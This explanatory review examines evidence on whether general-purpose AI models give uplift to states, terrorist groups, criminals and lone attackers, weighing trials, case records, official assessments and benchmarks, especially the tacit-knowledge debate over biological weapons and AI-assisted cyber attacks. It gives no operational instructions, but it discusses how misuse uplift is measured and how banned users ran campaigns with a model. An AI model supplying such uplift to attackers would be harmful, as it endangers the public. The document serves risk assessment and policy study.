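# Does general-purpose AI make states, terrorists and other attackers more capable? The evidence and how it is assessed

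## What it means for AI to change an attacker's capabilities

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can handle many kinds of task. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can draft letters, translate, write computer programs and answer chemistry questions. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and academic researchers have studied whether such models also help people attack others by breaking into computer networks, building biological or chemical weapons, planning terrorist violence or fighting wars.

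The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that performs a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". Most military software is specialised. A program that steers a missile or picks out submarines in sonar recordings does one job, and an armed force has to commission it, supply the data and maintain it. A general-purpose model is ready to use. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, but users can get it for a subscription or for free. The distinction between general-purpose and specialised AI is not sharp, and the report counts some models of biological molecules as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. Chat models can also now operate specialised scientific software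 for users who have never learned it.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Developers run most of them on their own computers, where they can add safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, and banning accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control.

### Who attacks, and what could change

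States have intelligence services and laboratories, and can spend years preparing an attack. Organised armed groups, from insurgencies to terrorist networks, can divide the work but seldom have many specialists. Criminals mostly want money, so they weigh the cost of an attack against the return, and they buy tools from one another. A lone individual relies on their own skills and savings and on what they can find with a search engine.

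The same model may help one type of attacker a great deal and another very little. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast AI's effects over the following two years by type of attacker and stage of attack. It expected unskilled criminals and activists to gain most, in tricking people into giving up passwords, though "from low base". It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network once inside, and novices none. Yet it judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, so the largest gain was not the most dangerous one. The forecast period has passed, but an assessment that gives a single answer for "attackers" still hides such differences.

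AI could change what attackers do in five ways:

- **More people able to attack.** Someone who lacked the skill to try now has enough of it.
- **Harder attacks becoming possible.** In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC expected AI to help skilled attackers find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.
- **Faster preparation.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI might cut one specialist design task in biology from weeks to days, though the models it tested still struggled to finish the whole task unaided.
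- **More attempts.** A fraudster who automates the writing of messages can send more of them.
- **Worse effects.** A thief who can summarise stolen files quickly finds the valuable ones sooner.

AI could make an attacker more capable in several ways at once. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of computer attacks, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. The AI of the time raised the expected harm in seven of the nine. No single factor (number of attackers, attempts, chance of success, damage) explained most of the rise, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. These results are estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Human experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios, and AI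 models standing in for experts supplied most of the other figures.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, which are called the baseline. A model's clear explanation of a piece of chemistry gives no uplift to someone with a textbook that explains it equally well.

People also use "uplift" more loosely than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists competing meanings: researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI; AISI uses the word for what bad actors could do with AI; and OpenAI has used it for how much one model improves on an earlier one. Two documents can therefore both report "uplift" after measuring different things.

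The measured effect of an AI model can depend more on the baseline than on the model itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of novices complete a task with a library, 20% with web search, 28% with last year's AI model and 30% with the new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with the library, raises it by half compared with web search, and barely changes it compared with last year's model. The last comparison gives the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Marginal risk is the right figure for deciding whether to release this one model, but it is a poor guide to the overall trend, because a developer who compares each release only with the previous one could report a negligible difference every time while the novices' success rate triples over a few years.

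Companies have written baselines into their safety policies. Many set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add protections. One such threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applies when a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" towards a weapon of mass destruction. It doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts as one of those tools, which makes a large difference to whether a new model reaches the threshold. AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so if rival models count, whatever a frontier model adds today soon becomes part of everyone's baseline.

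A baseline also needs to specify an attacker and a plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends defining uplift using an explicit model of the risk, including who is attacking and what they have to get right.

### An attack as a chain of steps

The simplest such model is a multiplication:

expected successful attacks = people who try × attempts each × chance that an attempt passes every step

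If the steps of an attack are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances of completing each one. Bunn (2006) used this structure in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and multiply the result by the harm each successful attack causes. They estimate every term without AI, then estimate most of them again with it. They leave out terms where a second estimate would add little, such as a step in a computer attack that already succeeds more than 85% of the time.

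In an invented example, fifty people make two attempts each, for a total of 100. Each attempt must pass step A (chance 0.8), step B (0.5) and step C (0.02). The chance of passing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.008.

| What changes | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008 | 0.8 | – |
| Step A becomes certain | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.25 times |
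| Steps A and B both become certain | 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.5 times |
| Step C rises from 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.024 | 2.4 | 3 times |
| Twice as many people try | 0.008 | 1.6 (in 200 attempts) | 2 times |

Perfect help with A and B together does less than a rise of four percentage points at C. Help with a single step can at most raise its chance of success, p, to 1, which multiplies the overall chance by 1/p. That multiplier is 1.25 for step A and 50 for step C. Step C is the bottleneck, the step at which most attempts fail, so an impressive demonstration of AI at any other step leaves most of the obstacle in place. The bottleneck in real attacks is disputed. It may be information, materials, money, or tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and is hard to write down.

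The ceiling applies to each step separately, so a tool that doubled the chance of success at each of three steps would multiply the overall chance by eight.

Real attacks violate several of the model's assumptions, most seriously the assumption that steps are independent. Suppose two steps each stop nine people in ten. Multiplying the probabilities implies that one person in a hundred passes both, but if the same skilled people pass each step, the correct figure is one in ten. Help with one step can also make another easier, since an attacker who saves months on A has more time for C. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling shared causes such as skill explicitly, but they keep the dependencies in their own calculations simple.

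Attackers can also find a way around a step. If AI gave them a second, independent way past step C, also with a 0.02 chance of success, their chance of getting past it would nearly double, to about 0.04, even if they got no better at the original method. Defenders also use AI, which lowers attackers' chances.

AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. Bunn expected a group's willingness to try to depend on its own estimate of success, a link that Murray and colleagues concede their calculations leave out. A model that made people more confident but no more competent would increase the number of attempts without changing each one's chance of success, and a trial that measured only competence would miss this effect. The number of attackers is also hard to estimate. When nine cybersecurity experts gave figures for one of the computer-attack scenarios, they differed much more over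 quantities, such as how many attackers there would be and how often they would try, than over the chances at each step.

So the product is a poor way to forecast. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that expert estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They concluded that such models are better for finding where experts disagree. The model has a similar, modest use in judging AI, since it requires anyone who claims that AI makes attacks more likely to name the term that AI changes.

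### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on those terms. From strongest to weakest as evidence that AI makes people better at attacking, they are trials with people, recorded cases, official judgements, interviews and tests of models. The order is nearly reversed if they are ranked by how much of each is available.

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Researchers report the difference with a confidence interval (or, in Bayesian statistics, a credible interval), the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. Randomized trials isolate cause better than any other method, provided that the group without AI does not use it anyway and the developer does not update the model during the trial. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in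 AI Evaluation* warns against treating one trial as evidence about AI in general, because it covers only one model, one task and one set of volunteers. Trials also need many participants when success is rare. Reliably distinguishing the 2% success rate at step C from 6% would take several hundred people in each group. With fifty in each, the researchers would expect one success against three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

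Unlike trials, recorded cases involve real attackers with real motives. They come from court files, journalism and threat intelligence (reports that companies and agencies publish on attackers they have observed). These cases show that people use AI and what they use it for, but seldom what the same people would have managed without it. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI, better detection or something unrelated, and that the sources rarely show which.

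Official judgements can draw on classified intelligence. The NCSC combines it with industry knowledge and published research, and attaches fixed probability terms such as "highly likely" to its conclusions. This breadth of sources is a reason to take its judgements seriously, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. The judgements can also become outdated. The 2024 assessment, for example, assumed that no breakthrough in AI would occur in the period it covered.

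Interviews with former attackers, investigators or weapons scientists can reveal things that leave no other trace, such as why a group gave up. But people misremember, and some have reasons to exaggerate. Interviews are better evidence of where attempts fail than of how much a new model would help.

Model tests, in which researchers give a model questions or tasks and score its output, come last because they usually involve no attacker. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. A model may do well on tidy exam questions but fail in a messy setting, or it may be more capable than its score suggests because testers failed to draw out what it can do. AISI raised one model's score on computer-security tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the software and instructions around it. Tests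 are still indispensable because they are cheap and quick enough to cover every new model, while a trial's results may apply to a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Why so much of the evidence is missing

The most direct experiment would give some people AI, withhold it from others, and see who builds a weapon, but nobody can run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish what they find, may violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The results can also be dangerous, because a paper showing exactly where a model helps would give attackers instructions.

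Researchers therefore study harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and draw conclusions about the dangerous tasks they resemble. The reliability of those conclusions depends on how closely the tasks match. A stand-in may require the same laboratory skill but leave out the difficulty of getting controlled materials, the need for secrecy and the danger to the person doing the work. In that case, it measures only some of the steps in the model.

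Much of what researchers learn stays unpublished. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their findings private. Bengio and colleagues report that developers publish their biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail or not at all, and consider it unclear whether these tests overstate or understate the risk.

Secrecy affects some of the four kinds of attacker more than others. Criminals and lone individuals end up in court, where evidence becomes public, and companies publish reports on the accounts they ban. But data on how states use AI is often classified. The lack of a published case is therefore weak evidence that a state has not used AI in a given way, and weaker than it would be for a criminal gang.

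## Whether knowledge is what holds attackers back

A chatbot supplies text, such as explanations, plans, corrections and computer code. This helps with the main obstacle if most attempted attacks fail because the people involved don't know enough, but only makes an easy step easier if they fail for lack of practical skill, materials, money, trustworthy partners or the will to carry on. Researchers disagree about which is true, most sharply for biological weapons, which could kill the most people and which almost nobody has managed to use.

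### The case for concern

*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026), an essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), argues that lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive, because planning and carrying out such attacks takes training. Manuals have always circulated, and nearly half of lone attackers consult them, but an AI model may be able to explain what went wrong, which a manual can't do. Klempner compares attackers who use AI to people who can't program but now build apps by describing what they want. He also cites a study that found 52.9% of lone attackers between 1990 and 2012 were socially isolated. Isolated attackers have no one to ask for help, and he thinks AI now fills the role of partner and mentor.

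The most exact part of his argument concerns persistence. Klempner holds that each time the effort of advancing a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. As a formula:

people who persist = people who start × (original effort ÷ effort now required)

If each doubling of the effort an attack takes halves the number of people who persist, then of 100 people, 50 would carry on after one doubling and 25 after two. By the same rule, advice that halved the effort would double the number who persist, even if it told them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. How much AI adds then depends on how much of the effort goes into finding things out. If that makes up a quarter of the effort, AI that removed all of it would lead only a third more people to persist. Testing the rule would take data on plots that people gave up, and few of those become known.

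Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI products for safety. His evidence about AI comes from the company's tests of what models would disclose, in which nobody tried to build anything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts the case more forcefully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the people able to cause mass death and the people who want to are mostly different people. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, are rare. Amodei fears that a model could give a "disturbed loner" the specialist's ability.

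Some invented figures show why this would matter so much. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 could build a certain weapon and 1,000 would like to. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1, and the negative correlation Amodei describes between them would make it smaller. If AI made one in 100 of the 1,000 capable, there would be ten people with both. Yet a trial of ordinary size would probably miss a rise in ability from one person in 10,000 to one in 100.

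Amodei expects a model to guide someone of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. This worries him more than the facts a model can supply. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He believes that models without safeguards are nearing the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. Amodei's company sells these models, which gives him a reason to overrate them. But the filters he defends account for close to 5% of what Anthropic spends on running some of its models.

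### Knowledge that does not fit on paper

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the best-known sceptic, agrees that lack of expertise is the main barrier to making biological weapons. She draws this conclusion in her 2014 book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so working with them takes specialised skill. She disputes that this skill can be passed on in writing.

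Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or formulas, including papers, laboratory protocols and a chatbot's answers. The rest is tacit, and she describes it as personal, communal or organisational. An individual builds up personal knowledge over years and may not notice some of the habits that make an experiment work. Others acquire it by working alongside that person for a long time. Communal knowledge is spread across a team, so most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's routines and ways of reasoning, including how it divides the work and whether it lets people learn from one another. On this view, even a gifted individual lacks some of the knowledge that a weapons programme needs.

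AI could supply only some of this knowledge. A model can describe tricks that many laboratories know but few write down, and it can cover many disciplines at once, which is part of what a team provides. It is much less clear how a model could pass on habits that experts have never noticed in themselves, since no one will have written about them.

The Soviet Union inadvertently tested whether written instructions are enough to make a biological weapon. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't make the weapon from the documents, and reaching production took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of experiments,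 and the final product differed from the original. The Stepnogorsk staff almost certainly had better instructions than a chatbot could assemble from public sources, and they had state support.

The Stepnogorsk case is a limited guide to the effect of AI. A factory must produce reliably and in bulk, which a small group need not do. The staff also started with documents, whereas people using a model can ask it questions. The visiting designers must have helped partly by talking, which a model could imitate, and partly by demonstrating, which it could not, but nobody knows how much each contributed.

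State programmes also struggled with management. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, summarise her comparison of the Soviet and American programmes. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led people to focus on following procedure, and even to fake results. The American programme suffered from divided management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority, and stayed weak. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, an earlier article with the same title as the book, concludes that gathering the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success.

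Secrecy makes management harder, and better answers to technical questions would not help with the problems it causes. Covert programmes usually begin with little expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, which stops their members from learning from one another. The prospect of an inspection or a police visit can make a programme halt work, move equipment or destroy documents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as examples.

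Yet the Soviet programme did succeed. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, notes that despite its inefficiency it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, and also made smallpox and plague agents by the ton. The organisational barriers delayed a determined state, and they may matter less to an individual, who has no departments to coordinate. Eden also asks whether the book's argument will still hold as new tools such as gene editing arrive. Her test, which also suits AI, is to find out which skills a new tool still requires, how often it fails, and why.

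### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, time, premises and some trained scientists, and it attempted biological and chemical attacks in the first half of the 1990s. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practical feel for working with bacteria.

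Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks apparently harmed no one. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, by Amodei's count, and injured hundreds. The comparison is useful because both efforts had the same leader, source of money and need for secrecy. When the study came out, Danzig attributed the difference to the skills required. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that biological work required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas an appropriately trained person could follow a chemical recipe. If he is right, written advice from AI should help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, though the chemical work would still require training.

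Bleek blames the failure on the cult's conduct as much as on the difficulty of the task. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have revived the biological programme on a whim. Members avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because they feared that the police could trace a purchase. They also moved on to large-scale production without confirming that what they had was harmful. When the police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a land deal, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept.

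People who worry about AI can argue that this case is less reassuring than it seems, because a competent adviser would have told the cult to check its work before expanding it. But the adviser could not have removed the fear of the police, and Asahara might not have listened. He concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort.

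Bleek also thinks the cult failed for several reasons, and that if it had got past one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. This suggests that a tool that helps with only one step would make little difference. The argument is much weaker for an adviser that helps a little with every step, because gains at successive steps multiply.

### Why most terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Successful biological attacks are too rare to show whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei notes that the apparent culprit, Bruce Ivins, was a biodefence researcher. A single attack in four decades, apparently by a specialist, is what one would expect if only specialists could carry one out, but also if hardly anyone wanted to.

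Research on how terrorists choose weapons gives some reason to think that few want to try new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Byman and Subrahmanian, 2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes terrorist groups as conservative in their methods. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it exposes members to surveillance. Familiar methods already produce fear and publicity. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. Even the attacks of September 11, 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

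Terrorist groups adopt technology once it is cheap and common, as Islamic State did with social media and encrypted messaging. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to follow that pattern, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They expect it to matter most in propaganda, recruitment and support work. They expect the least skilled attackers to become only modestly more competent, because untrained people fail through stress, inexperience, poor secrecy and bad logistics, which AI cannot eliminate. A complex operation also needs money, experience and people who trust one another.

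The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts attacks, not deaths, and reflects what terrorists chose when the alternatives were difficult and unreliable. If groups avoid new weapons because they tend to fail, making those weapons more reliable gives groups less reason to avoid them. Better technology would do less to weaken Byman and Subrahmanian's argument about motive, which is that most groups want political or symbolic effects, and that even a group as violent as Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect.

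They make an exception for cults and for individuals who want mass death or social collapse for its own sake. The FBI now classes some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists". These people have no supporters to lose, so the usual restraint doesn't apply, and many act outside the organisations that could supply expertise.

Amodei says the best objection to his own case is that potential attackers may be unwilling to use biological weapons. A biological attack may infect the attacker, has no appeal for someone with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It might also require months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. He still considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and the September 11 hijackers showed how long ideological terrorists will prepare. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible,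 but argues that a tiny chance per person can add up to a serious one across millions of people and several years.

Lack of knowledge can hold attackers back, but how much it matters depends on what share of people would carry out an attack if they knew how, which no one knows. A population of 300 million would contain thirty such people if the share were one in ten million, but probably none if it were one in ten billion. Model tests and laboratory trials don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

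### Materials, equipment and the speed of adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that AI will take decades to transform the economy. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reasons that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that move at different speeds. A reader might infer that attackers will also be slow to benefit.

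Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reject that inference in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A thief can start using a new model the same day, without having to rearrange a company's work or satisfy regulators. Their case on misuse therefore rests on two other claims. They argue that AI also helps defenders, and that someone planning a biological attack who has the information must still get materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical skill. They want governments to strengthen controls at those later steps, since controls there work against attackers with or without AI.

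Amodei cites a finding that weighs against relying on today's controls. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing genetic material from a dangerous virus. American law doesn't require such companies to screen their orders. The study shows that one barrier was low when the researchers tested it, but not that people placing such an order could do anything with the DNA they received.

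Money and materials also limit different weapons to different degrees. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Anthropic argues that materials have become less of a barrier in biology, because synthetic DNA is cheaper, kits are standardised and equipment is widely available. If materials become easier to get while skill stays scarce, lack of knowledge becomes a larger part of what holds attackers back, and help with knowledge becomes more useful to them.

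### How well the replies stand up

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has published the most direct challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors, who have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each skill. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years.

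Much of this agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years on local adaptation, and SecureBio's scientists also call expert judgement a real barrier. The disagreement is over whether a dangerous result requires such judgement. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their argument depends mostly on this claim, but nobody can responsibly publish the details that would support it, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

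Their published evidence is about how common the basic skills are. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Most students have teachers, working equipment and legal supplies, and don't need to hide, so a beginner working in secret would face more difficulty than these numbers suggest. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills and almost none of them attack, then something other than a lack of skill is keeping attacks rare, and AI can add little by teaching those skills.

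Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives more direct data on whether models can troubleshoot as well as inform. On a written test of problems in virology experiments, Claude went from scoring below specialists to scoring comfortably above them within a year, even though the specialists answered questions in their own fields. In a planning exercise, experts graded plans for acquiring a biological weapon much higher when the people writing them had a version of Claude without safeguards than when they had only the internet. In 2024 Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants and basic, harmless procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI.

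The first two results don't help resolve the dispute, because they concern writing, and no one doubts that AI can improve a document. The pilot does bear on tacit knowledge. Anthropic took the beginners' success as a hint that the barrier may be lower than many have suggested, but stressed that the procedures were fairly basic. A pilot with eight people can also reveal only the largest effects, and AI cannot raise the success rate on a task that everyone can manage.

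Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has two answers to the claim about troubleshooting. The first is that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors which a beginner wouldn't notice. That was a fair point about the models in the experiments she refers to, but it gets weaker as models make fewer errors. The second is that even flawless instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions, a difficulty that more accurate models don't remove. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a small example. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and could make little of the results. Claude could explain the terms, but she expected that using the information without more expertise would take exhausting effort.

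Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make an explosive and carried out the complex chemistry alone, and they argue that language models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged their guidance accurate.

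The evidence consists of one attacker and a set of transcripts, and no beginner tried to follow the advice. The attacker's skill was also in chemistry, where Danzig expected written recipes to help most. Bleek mentions that Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the 2011 terrorist attacks in Norway, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but no evidence emerged that he obtained any.

No data support the suggestion that attackers who failed in the past would have succeeded with good advice. It is a plausible reading of Aum Shinrikyo, but it can't be tested. Amodei's argument from the pace of progress has a better basis. He recalls that sceptics first said models offered nothing beyond a search engine, and then that models couldn't help from start to finish. Objections about what models cannot do need checking again with every new model, unlike objections about money, secrecy or intent.

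The two sides disagree least about people who already have training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to test the answers in a laboratory. Anthropic has also turned its attention to skilled users. It says it aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mainly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons, because those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company can no longer say this of its current models. If skilled people gain most, the number of potential attackers grows little, but the most capable of them become more dangerous.

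Computer attacks differ because nearly all of the attacker's work is text and code. The attacker doesn't have to learn how to handle a living organism, and a model can carry out a step itself instead of explaining it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes in a heading that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company describes individuals who sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken several skilled operators a year earlier.

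Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) offer a statistical version of the claim in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. However, Claude graded the skill, and the sample contains only people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are the best at avoiding detection, the true link could be stronger. Still, this is evidence from real attackers, which the biological argument lacks.

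### What trials and recorded cases should show

A laboratory trial with beginners has three possible outcomes, each favouring a different view. If participants with AI succeed at tasks that those with only web search fail, then missing knowledge was the obstacle and the model supplied it. If both groups fail, tacit skill is a real barrier and the model doesn't help people overcome it. If both succeed, SecureBio is right that inexperience protects us little, and the model isn't the reason people succeed. The success rate of the group without AI therefore matters as much as the gap between the groups.

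Recorded cases can help settle the other half of the dispute, about materials, nerve and intent. The continued absence of biological attacks would be weak evidence, since Amodei also expects a delay. A change in the kinds of people who attempt particular projects would be more informative, for instance if people with no training got well into projects that only specialists used to try. Few of the writers state their predictions this exactly, so the predictions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

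| Actor | Likely bottlenecks | What to expect if missing knowledge is the main limit | What to expect if other things are |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Coordinating many stages of work, political priority, hiding from inspectors | Trials: specialists with AI finish hard tasks much sooner. Cases: programmes need fewer people and less time | Trials: specialists save time at the desk but still need long rounds of testing. Cases: programmes stall over management and secrecy, as before |
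| Organised armed groups | Few specialists, money, secrecy, preference for proven weapons, supporters' reactions | Trials: teams without a specialist complete tasks with several stages. Cases: groups take up unfamiliar weapons | Trials: teams write better plans but fail at the practical stages. Cases: AI goes into propaganda, fraud and somewhat better planning of attacks with guns and bombs |
| Criminals, in computer attacks | Skilled labour, time, expected profit | Trials: people with little training break into practice networks. Cases: individuals run campaigns that used to take a team | Trials: people who are already skilled gain most. Cases: fraud increases, but experienced gangs still do the worst damage |
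| Lone individuals | Practical skill, materials, patience, isolation, intent | Trials: beginners with AI complete laboratory tasks that beginners with web search cannot. Cases: untrained people get further with weapons that only specialists used to attempt | Trials: written plans improve but laboratory results hardly change. Cases: attackers use AI to plan familiar kinds of violence, and plots still collapse through nerves, mistakes and arrest |

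## Tests of what AI models can do and what they will provide

Model tests are the cheapest kind of evidence. They can measure ability, such as whether a model can correctly diagnose a failed virology experiment, or availability, meaning whether the product the public uses will give that help to someone who wants to hurt people.

Adam Hadley, who runs the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, argues in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a model's ability sets the upper limit on the help it could give, while its safeguards determine how much of that help reaches a user. A test that doesn't separate ability from safeguards can mislead in either direction. If a model refuses a question, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. If it agrees but gets the chemistry wrong, a count of refusals records a failed safeguard even though the user gained nothing. Researchers who want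 to measure ability therefore often use a version of the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its planning exercise on biological weapons. Those who want to measure what the model will provide use the public website or app.

### Ability in biology and computer security

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025, is one of the hardest written tests of practical biology. Its 322 questions cover problems that come up in virology laboratories, and many include images. The questions are meant to test skills that people normally learn at the bench and can't easily look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

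That result counts against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which a model can only repeat what textbooks contain. It doesn't show that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work. Whoever wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the relevant image and described the problem in the right terms. A beginner working alone would have to do all of that before asking the model for help.

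Several generations of models have followed o3, so its score of 43.8% is a poor guide to what current models can do. But once a model beats nearly all specialists, a higher score on the same test shows that it answers more of these questions correctly, but not whether an untrained person would get further in a laboratory with its help.

Tests of computer security come closer to the real activity, because a model can carry out the steps itself on a practice network. Claude Mythos Preview drew the most attention in 2026. In April, Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of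 the earlier trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was harder to establish.

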